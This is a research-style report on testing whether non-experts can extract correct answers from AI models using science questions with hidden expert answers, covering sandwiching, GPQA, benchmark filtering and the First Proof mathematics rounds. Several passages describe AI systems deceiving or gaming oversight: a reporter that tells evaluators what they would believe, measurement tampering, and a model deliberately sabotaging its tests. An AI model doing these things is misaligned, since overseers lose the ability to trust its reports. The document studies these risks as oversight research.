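# Hidden expert answers in science as a test of whether people can draw knowledge they lack out of AI models

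## The problem, and what a hidden answer adds

AI models can answer questions that the people using them cannot, and those people then have trouble telling a right answer from a convincing wrong one. A hidden-answer test measures how well they can tell the difference. Researchers take scientific questions that experts have already settled and hide the answers from both the model and the people questioning it. Those people work with the model until they reach a conclusion, which the researchers then compare with the experts' answer. The test is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research concerned with supervising systems that know or can do more than their supervisors.

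Suppose a chemist asks a model what entropy string theory, which treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings, gives for a certain five-dimensional black hole with three kinds of charge. The model returns a page of derivation with no caveats, ending in 2π√(N₁N₅n), where the three letters count the charges. This formula is correct, but if the page had ended in 4π√(N₁N₅n), the chemist would not have noticed the error, because the steps would have looked just as orderly. The chemist can easily look up this formula, but not the result of a calculation that a string theorist finished last week and has shown to nobody. For that, the chemist has only the model and whatever checks a non-physicist can devise.

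### Why human judgment stops being enough

Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works while the raters can tell which answer is better. If the chemist were the rater, training would favour orderly steps and a firm tone, and would favour the correct factor of 2π only by luck. Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) writes in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that machine learning relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model, and that this becomes a bigger problem as models improve.

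Training on fallible raters' labels may still work. Raters might label only the cases they are sure of, and a model may find the real structure of a subject easier to learn than its raters' mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports that strong models trained on labels from much weaker ones consistently outperformed those weaker models, but simple training left them far short of their full ability. To set the human baseline for Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising earlier methods on small open models. They recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability.

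A deeper version of the problem is called eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI system that runs the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some footage looks good only because somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or interfered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering. So the developers add a second component, the reporter, which uses the prediction model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple scenes where people are confident of the truth.

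Two different kinds of reporter would score perfectly on those scenes. A "direct translator" puts the prediction model's own representation of the room into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only in scenes too complex for people to follow, which are the scenes a reporter is needed for. Where people have mislabelled a training scene, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistake.

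Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a formal version of this worry. They model the situation as a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the system's decisions and the reward it gets in training. A fact is latent if the developers cannot observe it, in which case the training reward cannot depend on it directly. In their example, a system reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can reward it for correct answers about rainfall but not about sunshine, which nobody has measured, even though the system may be able to infer sunshine from the other measurements.

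They proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, because such feedback cannot distinguish an honest system from one that simulates the evaluator. This training may still work in some cases, and the theorem does not rule out strategies that use something besides behaviour. But a developer whose model seems honest after this training cannot cite the training as proof, and needs another way to check.

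This problem can arise even when the human has all the data. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a person, who sees every point but can't interpret them. The chemist, with the whole derivation on the screen, is in much the same position.

### Solving, reporting and convincing

People often confuse three separate questions: whether the model can solve the problem, whether it reports what it knows, and whether the person ends up rightly convinced. In a made-up example, suppose a model faces 100 string theory questions. After physicists fine-tune it on good examples, it gets 80 right. When the chemist simply asks, it gets 65 right. The chemist accepts 90 of those replies, 60 of them right and 30 wrong.

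The 80 measures what the model can do. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning or a few worked examples in the prompt, makes it perform well. If a capable model does badly when somebody just asks, they call it misaligned on that task. The drop from 80 to 65 is misalignment in this sense. Honesty would not help with the 20 questions that the model cannot solve, because a model can honestly report a false belief.

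Anyone who relies on the chemist's work should worry about the 30 wrong answers the chemist accepted, but most science benchmarks don't test whether a person would accept a wrong answer. They compare a model's replies with an answer key, and no person has to decide whether to believe them. They therefore measure only the model's problem-solving, and they underestimate it when a plain question fails to bring out all the model can do. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave human participants some questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions from 2020, and believed they were the first to do so.

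From here on, elicitation means getting a model to state what it knows in a form the questioner can rightly rely on. Burns and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for training that brings out a strong model's existing abilities. The wider sense also includes whether the person can tell which answers to trust. A chemist who accepts everything from a model that is right 95% of the time will hold mostly true beliefs but won't know which ones are false.

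A hidden answer lets researchers score the person's conclusion and the model's reply separately against the same standard. It also keeps participants from grading their own answers, since they would count the 30 wrong ones as successes.

### From health advice to sandwiching

The experimental design goes back to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, which Ajeya Cotra (2021) wrote while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra started with the example of health advice. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, plausibly enough for it to give better advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it tended to continue a conversation as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model could get the best advice it could give, and how they could tell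 when they had it.

Cotra set aside games such as Go. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but nobody has to judge the moves because the result of each game provides an exact training signal. Cotra was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, which have no such simple signal. A question with a hidden answer combines features of both. It has a definite answer, often a number or a formula, but participants get no more signal from it than from a request for advice.

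Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable, then helping the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. In one version, experts in economics or physics fine-tune a model to answer long questions in their field. People who know very little about the field then try to get equally good answers by some process of their own. Cotra guessed that this process would combine methods such as using models to explain technical terms or summarise papers, splitting a problem among many people, and getting the model to give its reasons in simpler language.

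The design depends on keeping experts out of the training. One commenter on the post insisted that they be "completely and totally absent", along with any data from them, and Cotra agreed and regretted not having stressed this more. Another commenter worried that the problem would be too easy, because anyone who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 can fine-tune it on a corpus of such advice. Doing so would improve the advice, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to manage in a field without experts, which was the purpose of the exercise.

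In the same discussion, a commenter raised a harder objection by comparing the participants to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but not the law, and the lawyer is in the reverse position. The commenter argued that people have faced this problem for centuries and still have no good practical solution. Cotra agreed that sandwiching might need new ideas and thought that attempting it could help produce them. The comparison seems a good reason to expect modest results from simple methods, but a weaker reason not to run the experiment. A client can rarely compare a contract with the one an owner who knew the law would have obtained, whereas a sandwiching experiment always includes the equivalent comparison.

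Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure with three roles:

- The **participants** understand the task but lack knowledge or skills they would need to do it reliably alone. Their goal is to perform it reliably with the model's help and to gain "justified confidence" that they are doing so.
- The **model** has most or all of the relevant knowledge, but nobody can count on it to apply that knowledge when asked.
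- The **experts** can do the task and judge it. They give no help and no written material, and come in only at the end, to evaluate the result.

The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, participants keep trying until they are convinced that the model performs well, and experts then check whether they are right. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt without the experts' verdict, because no such verdict will be available in the situations that matter most.

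In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing answers to multiple-choice questions. Participants who simply chatted with a model scored higher than the model did and higher than they did unaided. An answer key replaces the experts in the same way. It is cheaper than keeping physicists on call, and researchers can judge every participant by the same standard. But they can no longer see how well the model would have done under careful expert supervision, so they lose one natural upper limit to compare against.

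### The string theory proposal

The idea of using research-level science came up in December 2023, in the debate over OpenAI's weak-teacher experiments. Jan Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, hoped that training a model to tell the truth on questions people can answer would make it do the same on harder questions they cannot. Leike, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, conceded that using this where no ground truth exists involves a "leap of faith on generalization". Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage in the newsletter *AI 43 Functional Discoveries* and doubted that the model would generalize this way. If even a few training answers are wrong, Mowshowitz argued, the model will learn something close to truth but different from it, such as what the grading system marks as correct.

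A reader's comment under the newsletter suggested a way to shorten the leap. Researchers could test their methods on the models they are worried about, in a field that closely resembles the one they care about and is about as hard, but where someone already has the answers. The comment proposed string theory as a stand-in for theoretical research on AI alignment. Researchers would see whether their methods could reproduce important results in string theory without help from string theorists.

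Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research very likely wrote the comment. The commenter promised a post relating the OpenAI paper to work on measurement tampering, in which an AI system corrupts the measurements people use to judge it. Greenblatt (2023) addressed that subject on 23 December in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*.

Under the proposal, researchers have to extrapolate from one field to another instead of across a jump in ability. The OpenAI experiments used weak models as teachers, so anyone who applies their results to people supervising a far stronger system has to assume that the findings still hold at that level. With string theory as the testbed, the model stays the same and only the field changes, though success in one field may not carry over to another. Radhakrishnan gave a reason to think that suitable fields exist: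 the subjects people can check are not always easier than the ones they cannot. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as making advanced AI safe, and may look more tractable only because people have worked on it more.

The comment also said that researchers would need to test several fields, to catch a method that happens to suit only one of them. The author was "reasonably optimistic" about finding close matches for models up to a moderately superhuman level, but did not expect the approach to work on a model that was deliberately sabotaging its tests, since such a model could probably tell which fields have answers to check against. Well-known results are also a problem, because a model that has read the answer in training can repeat it without working it out.

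### Two senses of superhuman

"Superhuman" can mean better than a particular group of people or better than everyone. Cotra used the weaker sense for GPT-3, which might do better than Reddit users on health but not better than doctors, and the stronger sense for systems like AlphaGo Zero, which beats every human player. In 2021, Cotra could find models that were superhuman in the stronger sense only in sharply defined domains such as games, though the list has grown since.

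Hidden answers test the weaker sense directly. The model may know more than the participants, and the experts know enough to say whether the participants drew that knowledge out. Whether a question is too hard depends on the field of the person asking. A string theorist would find the reply that was beyond the chemist routine, but would be just as lost on a question about the yield of an unfamiliar reaction. Participants can therefore be very able scientists from the wrong field, who are better stand-ins than laypeople for those who may one day have to supervise a stronger model.

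Nobody can write an answer key for beyond-expert knowledge, meaning something a model knows that no human expert does, so evidence about it has to come by inference. In Cotra's version, if a method has worked in several fields and for participants at several levels of ability, without ever using the experts' knowledge, there is no particular reason for it to fail just as the model overtakes the best human.

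The latent-knowledge problem is a possible reason. Hidden answers will expose a model that tells participants what they would have believed anyway, because those beliefs will often differ from the hidden answers. But a model that has learned to give whatever answer the best human experts would accept will go undetected. It gets full marks on every question the experts have answered correctly, so its scores match an honest model's.

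## Choosing questions the participants cannot answer

A question suits a hidden-answer test if the participants cannot answer it, experts agree on the answer, and the model gets it right some of the time. It should also be hard to guess and resemble the work the researchers care about. If a question fails any of these conditions, the researchers will misinterpret its score.

### What goes wrong when a condition fails

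Participants must be unable to answer the questions even with plenty of time and a search engine, because what they already know can be mistaken for skill in questioning the model. For example, a participant might know the answers to 40 of 100 questions, while the model is right 60% of the time. If the participant answers those 40 alone and copies the model's answers to the other 60, they would score 40 + 36 = 76. This is higher than either would score alone, even though the participant never judged whether the model's answers were right.

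Something like this may have happened in the chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which participants scored 57% on exam questions without the model and 75% with it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that assisted participants were less likely to be right when they had talked to the model for more than one turn. This may be because hard questions led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people who answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

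Bowman and colleagues removed one participant from each group of five for knowing too much. On the exam questions, the removed participant scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. The design requires participants who need help, but removing those who don't makes it harder to see cases where help makes no difference. The paper calls this a "real but unavoidable selection effect".

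Experts have to agree on each answer, because otherwise the answer key may be wrong. If it is wrong, participants lose the mark for accepting a correct reply from the model and gain it for making the same mistake as the experts.

The model should know the answer some of the time, but not always. If it never does, participants have nothing to draw out, however well they ask, and researchers may blame the elicitation method for the low score. If the model is always right, a participant who believes everything it says gets full marks. Recchia and colleagues aimed between these extremes, with questions that a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Copying its answers would earn 75%, so a method had to score higher than that to show that participants were judging the replies.

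How much a participant gains by spotting a wrong reply depends on the question's format. Rejecting one of two options gives the right answer, but rejecting one of four leaves three. Without options, the participant must get a better answer out of the model or give up, so it makes sense to give some credit for declining to answer.

Which questions are useful also depends on the model. On the 50 unpublished physics problems that Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected in *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6-Astra scored 98% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 54% when both could search the web. These problems are therefore well suited to an experiment with DeepSeek but nearly useless for one with Astra.

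Guessing is easiest on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right, and guessers can often do better. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. Some of this takes skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models that saw only the options recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the missing question probably was. But a participant who succeeds this way has learned to eliminate options, which will not help on questions without them.

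Participants can still guess some answers when they are not given options. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* that physics results often come out as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details of the system, so their questions ask for answers such as long decimals or large whole numbers. The black-hole entropy from the previous section, 2π√(N₁N₅n), would make a poor question even if nobody had published it, because the square root of the product of the charges is a natural first guess and only the factor of 2π would be left to find.

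The last condition is that the questions resemble the work that matters, which tends to make the answers harder to check. *FrontierScience*, which Wang, Lin and colleagues wrote for OpenAI, has two kinds of question. The olympiad-style questions have a short answer, which in physics and chemistry is a single number or expression. The research tasks are closer to what a scientist does, and a model grades each reply against a ten-point list of requirements, with seven points counting as success. OpenAI concedes that this is less objective than checking a final answer.

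If the test questions don't closely resemble the work researchers care about, they may learn little about that work even from a sound experiment. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into a calculation. A method that helps participants judge the calculation may not help them with the earlier steps.

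Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual approach to writing hard questions is obsolete. Those questions are text-only, easy to grade, take experts a few hours and are still beyond AI systems. The article recommends giving up at least one of these features. A hidden-answer test requires none of them, as long as experts have the answer. The experts don't have to be better than the model at finding it. For example, a chemist who spent a month measuring something has the answer even if a model could predict it in a minute.

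### GPQA

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built *GPQA* ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), the first large set of questions made for experiments of this kind. The questions cover physics, chemistry and biology. A specialist with a PhD, or working towards one, wrote each question and its four answer options. A second specialist in the field tried to answer it and commented, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. Three people with similar training in other fields then attempted it. They could use the whole web except AI assistants and earn large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question.

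Across all 546 questions, the experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%. The gap was widest in chemistry, at 72% for experts and 31% for non-experts. The figures were 57% and 33% in physics, and 67% and 43% in biology. Non-experts could perhaps look up more of what they needed in biology.

With an expert score of 65%, many of the questions could be faulty. Rein and colleagues read the experts' answers and found that, in a quarter of the disagreements with the writer, the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the score to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions may be faulty. A model's score is easy to interpret up to about 74%. Beyond that, gains on the full set may come partly from predicting the writers' mistakes.

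One quantum-computing question, for example, asks for the "Kraus operators" of a state, although Kraus operators describe processes that act on states. The second validator noticed the error, but after the only round of revision. The first validator had accepted the writer's answer anyway, and had remarked that a solver could find it without the calculation by checking which options satisfied two general conditions.

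Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both experts got it right, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. At most one of the three non-experts could get it right. Diamond should therefore contain far fewer faulty questions than the full set, though two experts can still agree on a wrong answer.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the questions came out in November 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and beat PhD-holders whom the company recruited to answer the same questions. By field, o1 scored 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

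By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page says the firm no longer tests new models on the questions because the top scores are already too close to the maximum.

GPQA therefore no longer works for sandwiching a frontier model. A participant who copied GPT-6 Astra's answers would score 96%, far above the experts. Researchers can still pair the questions with a weaker model, such as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 54% according to Vals AI. They would also have to control which search tools participants use. Non-experts scored 34% with web search in 2023, but a search may now return an AI-written answer at the top of the page.

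### How filtering distorts the score

Researchers who want hard questions usually write more than they need and keep the ones that people or models got wrong. Some of those questions were answered wrong only by chance, so if researchers use the same answers to measure difficulty, the questions will seem harder than they are.

Suppose that non-experts have a 40% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and experts have an 80% chance, so the true gap is 40 points. Three non-experts try every question, and the researchers keep those that at most one of them got right. All three will miss about 216 questions (0.6³ = 21.6%), and exactly one will be right on about 432 (3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 43.2%). About 648 questions remain, on which the non-experts gave 432 correct answers in 1,944 attempts, or 22%. The gap now looks like 58 points, although the questions kept are no harder than the rest.

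New participants would still score 40% on the chosen questions. If researchers gave them a useless elicitation method and compared their score with the 22% baseline, the method would seem to close 31% of the gap between that baseline and the experts' 80%, since (40 − 22) ÷ (80 − 22) ≈ 0.31.

GPQA Diamond used the same rule for non-experts. Non-experts' original answers to its 198 questions were about 22% correct, below the 25% expected from guessing. Experts' original answers were about 81% correct, but those answers also helped decide which questions were included. OpenAI now quotes an expert baseline of 70%. Different recruits may explain part of the drop, but a drop would be expected anyway because the original answers were used to select the questions. Artificial Analysis avoids the skewed figures by printing 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts beside Diamond, but those figures describe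 the full GPQA collection.

Real questions vary in difficulty, so a filter picks out some that are truly harder. New non-experts would probably score between the filtered figure and the original one. Researchers can find out where by choosing the questions with one group of people and measuring the baseline with another.

Removing questions that a model answers correctly creates a different bias, against that model. If two models each get half of 1,000 questions right and their mistakes are independent, removing the 500 that the first solved leaves it with a score of zero, while the second still scores about 50%. FrontierScience's question writers tested their drafts on OpenAI's internal models and reworked or dropped those the models handled well. OpenAI expects this to bias the results somewhat against its own models. GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad questions with 77%, one point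 ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so its real lead may be larger.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of questions by removing those a language model found easy, and repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. Stronger filtering models left harder questions, but the ranking of the tested models changed with the choice of filter. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model. The remaining questions also included too many on which the human annotators had disagreed.

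Keeping only the questions a model fails raises the share of disputed and faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong on them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, and a model solves 90% of the sound questions but never matches a wrong answer. Removing the questions it gets right leaves 95 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%. A starting rate of 5% is realistic. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of its difficult mathematics problems and cautiously assumed 10%. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, reports a similar concentration. In a manual check of 120 items, doubtful labels became more common only among the hardest.

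Filtering questions with a large pool of models makes comparisons between models fairer than filtering with a single one. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, kept questions that were hard for a pool of models, then tested the effect of removing models from the pool. The ranking held, and the bias stayed within 3% for mid-ranked models. But using a pool does not remove faulty questions that all of the models fail.

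Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI agents could solve because they wanted a fair sample of theoretical physics. Sandwiching experiments with hidden answers need such problems for another reason. If nearly every AI reply is wrong, a participant can do well by rejecting them all, which takes no more judgment than copying the AI's answers.

### Mathematics, physics and chemistry compared

The cost of a question depends mostly on how close it comes to research. GPQA cost about $120,000. Each question took roughly two hours of expert time at almost $100 an hour, or about $200. A full CritPt challenge took more than 40 hours, which would cost about $4,000 at the same rate. The First Proof project in mathematics used unpublished research problems and had people assess the proofs, so much of the cost came after the models had answered.

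Chemistry questions can also contain clues that help participants check a reply. One FrontierScience sample asks for the structures of five compounds and gives the molar masses of several. The masses help make the answer unique, but they also let a participant who knows no chemistry catch some wrong structures by adding up the atomic weights. To learn how people manage without this check, researchers should leave out the masses, provided the question still has only one answer.

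| | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supply of unpublished answers** | Results from unfinished papers, until the authors publish them | Calculations left in research notes, and published ones with changed parameters | Measurements that laboratories have made but not released |
| **Objectivity of checking** | Very high for numbers; proofs need an expert reader or proof-checking software | High for numbers, if the question fixes units and conventions | Mixed: measurements need an error margin, and explanations need a list of requirements |
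| **Cost per question** | Low to write if the result already exists; grading proofs by hand takes expert time | About $200 for a GPQA question; about $4,000 for a challenge like those of Zhu and colleagues | About $200 for a GPQA question; a new measurement adds laboratory costs |
| **Ease of guessing** | Low for proofs, higher for small whole numbers | High for common values such as 0, 1/2 or π; low for long decimals | High for the direction of a trend; low for a full structure |

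## Mathematics: proofs that have not been published

A mathematician writing a long paper usually proves several lemmas, smaller results needed for the main one, months before the paper appears. Until it appears, no model should have read those proofs. First Proof, a project that research mathematicians launched in February 2026, uses such results to test AI systems. It has run three rounds, called batches.

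### The first batch

On 5 February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had solved each in roughly five pages or less and believed the answers had never appeared in public. They put encrypted copies of the answers online and released the readable versions on 13 February. The encryption kept the answers from the models until then and committed the authors to their solutions before they had seen anyone else's.

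The group tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the models wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. But a proof almost identical to the ninth already existed, and Tammy Kolda, who set the tenth, found the main idea of the model's solution in an older paper. Kolda still judged the model's solution better than the official one because it needed less computation. The first question's author had once posted a rough sketch of the proof on a homepage, but this did not help ChatGPT, which cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof.

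Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that anyone could enter with any system, and that the entrants together solved at least six of the ten problems. It was hard to tell how much the models had done alone. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how staff ran an unreleased model and sometimes suggested it retry strategies that had looked promising. They asked it to expand some proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. Each of these steps can add human knowledge to the result.

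Correctness was also hard to establish. The organisers had set no grading scheme, so mathematicians discussed the submissions on a message board, and some proofs were nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI at first believed its proof for the second question was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

### The second and third batches

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

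1. **Choosing problems.** Mathematicians offered unpublished results with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss them with any AI system except under zero data retention, where the provider keeps no copy of the exchange. Each wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. An expert checked each human proof.
2. **Trying them out.** The authors gave the problems to several leading models. The organisers dropped two problems because the answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten that went into the test.
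3. **Running the systems.** Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. One entrant was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself. The others were harnesses, programs that call models many times to divide up a problem and check the work. ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built one called ProofCouncil, and teams at UCLA and Princeton built the other two.
4. **Grading.** About 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three of them read each submission without knowing which system had produced it. They rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection.

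A submission passed if it got one of the top two grades. When referees were unsure whether a mathematical gap was minor or major, the organisers asked whether they would trust a competent specialist to fix it without their reviewing the correction, and the gap counted as minor only if they said yes.

The systems produced 39 submissions, of which 17 passed. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT on five each, and the Princeton harness, which had technical faults, on one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that, according to Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature but were not clearly harder than the rest.

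In October 2026, the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems and introduced negative marks, so a wrong proof scored worse than no submission. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra, working without a harness, solved seven. Humanize, a harness built on the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none. Between them, the five systems solved all ten problems.

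*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the other scores. MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved four problems. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five, so three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. Its submitted proofs were therefore more reliable than its total score suggests.

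| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Results published** | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| **Longest human proof** | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| **Who ran the systems** | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| **Who judged the proofs** | Anyone, in open discussion | About 30 referees, blind | About 30 referees, blind |
| **Best public system** | 2 of 10 in the organisers' trials | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
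| **Solved by at least one entrant** | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |

### Grading a proof that differs from the hidden one

Researchers can mark a numerical answer by comparing it with the hidden one, but a theorem can have many correct proofs, and comparing their conclusions doesn't help much. One second-batch problem, about a mathematical relative of the paper Möbius band, asked for a proof that a certain quantity equals √3, so every complete submission would end with the same statement. Another asked whether a heat equation with random noise can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Someone who guessed would be right half the time, and ChatGPT correctly concluded that it cannot, but its argument was faulty. A wrong conclusion is more informative, because it shows that the proof must contain an error. On two problems, the Princeton harness submitted attempted proofs of false statements,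 and the referees rejected both.

On one problem, the hidden answer and the best submission proved different results. The problem involves a set of weights that add up to 1, each with a coin that lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the weights whose coins land heads add up to at least p, with probability at least p. The hidden proof covers every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The two sets of positive results overlap only at tiny values of p. All three referees nevertheless recommended minor revisions and considered the mathematics correct and new.

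ProofCouncil's proof for the heat equation also took a different route from the human proof, proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result and received three ratings of essentially flawless. On a problem in algebraic combinatorics, three systems found three different correct formulas, all different from the authors' formula. Referees would have failed all of these submissions if they had used the hidden proofs as answer keys.

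Referees can still learn from the hidden proof which conclusion is right, where the difficulty lies and at least one way to overcome it. On a geometry problem that no system solved, a referee could see that ProofCouncil had found some of the author's ideas but had missed the most novel one. But when a proof takes an unfamiliar route, the referee has to judge it on its own merits, and so has to be able to referee the paper without a model solution.

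*PACE* (2026), a benchmark of 51 tasks from 24 papers, gives evaluators more structure. They see the original proof, a list of what a proof must establish and scoring notes, all hidden from the systems being tested. The list makes marking more consistent, but one based too closely on a single proof could penalise a valid shortcut. Machine-checked proofs don't need referees, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that most research mathematics cannot yet be tested that way.

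### What the referees found

Referees of the second batch repeatedly found proofs that explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. One submission from the UCLA harness explained that (d−1)−b = d−b−1. On a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence between objects, ChatGPT wrote a clear solution that spent a long time on easy material. At the crucial step, it gave a vague paragraph saying that the claim followed from standard arguments, which were not sufficient. It also cited several important works unrelated to the claim.

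Unsupported citations were common at these points. In the geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such statement. For the coin problem, both ChatGPT and the UCLA harness relied on two lemmas that the referees could not find in the cited sources. The referees built a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. A slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would settle a version of an open conjecture.

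Sometimes the missing step may well be true. ProofCouncil's solution to the matroid problem depended on a supposedly known fact. One citation for it proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably correct, but after a long discussion they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected the solution.

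ChatGPT's faulty proof for the heat equation contained a smaller error, which was to treat a theorem that holds "almost everywhere", meaning outside a set of size zero, as if it held everywhere. The difference between the two was the central difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues write that this error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

### Why a non-specialist would miss these errors

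A mathematician from another field would probably start with the steps they could follow. In these proofs, those steps are mostly routine and mostly right, so the reader grows more confident with each page. The hard step may then take only one paragraph, which looks like all the others. A specialist would expect that step to take several pages and would stop at the paragraph.

Mohammed Abouzaid's comments on the first batch show how a specialist reads a proof. The question was whether a surface made of flat pieces could be smoothed in a particular way. The models smoothed it near each corner and edge and then joined the results. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap because their answers contained no discussion of whether the separate choices were compatible, and he then found the mistake by reading carefully. A reader who didn't know to check compatibility would have had to notice the faulty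 sentence without that clue.

Some bad citations are easier to catch than others. Anyone with access to the earlier geometry paper can see that Proposition 9.1 does not contain the quoted theorem. It is harder to reject a lemma when the cited source has several similar results, because specialists often leave the last few steps to the reader. And when a proof appeals to "standard arguments", only someone who knows the field can say that no such argument exists.

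How well a proof is written is a poor guide to whether it is correct. The matroid proof with the missing step was easy to read, while a correct topology proof from the UCLA harness was, in one referee's view, the worst written of the four attempts at its problem. Moskowitz reports that mathematicians took hours to decipher some correct solutions, and that Abouzaid considered the difficulty of checking solutions one of the batch's main findings. Specialists found checking hard even with the human proof available, so outsiders without that proof should find it much harder.

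Outsiders can do some checks themselves, perhaps with a model suggesting which one to try. One is to test the simplest case. Paul Nelson, who set a question in the first batch, looked at what a model's strategy implied when n = 1 and showed that it could not work. Another is to change the scale. A referee refuted two inequalities from the Princeton harness by scaling every length by a factor c, which multiplied one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵.

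### The missing experiment: judging proofs with a model's help

First Proof tests models working alone, as most science benchmarks do. Researchers could also use its referees' verdicts to test whether people from outside a field can tell which proofs to believe.

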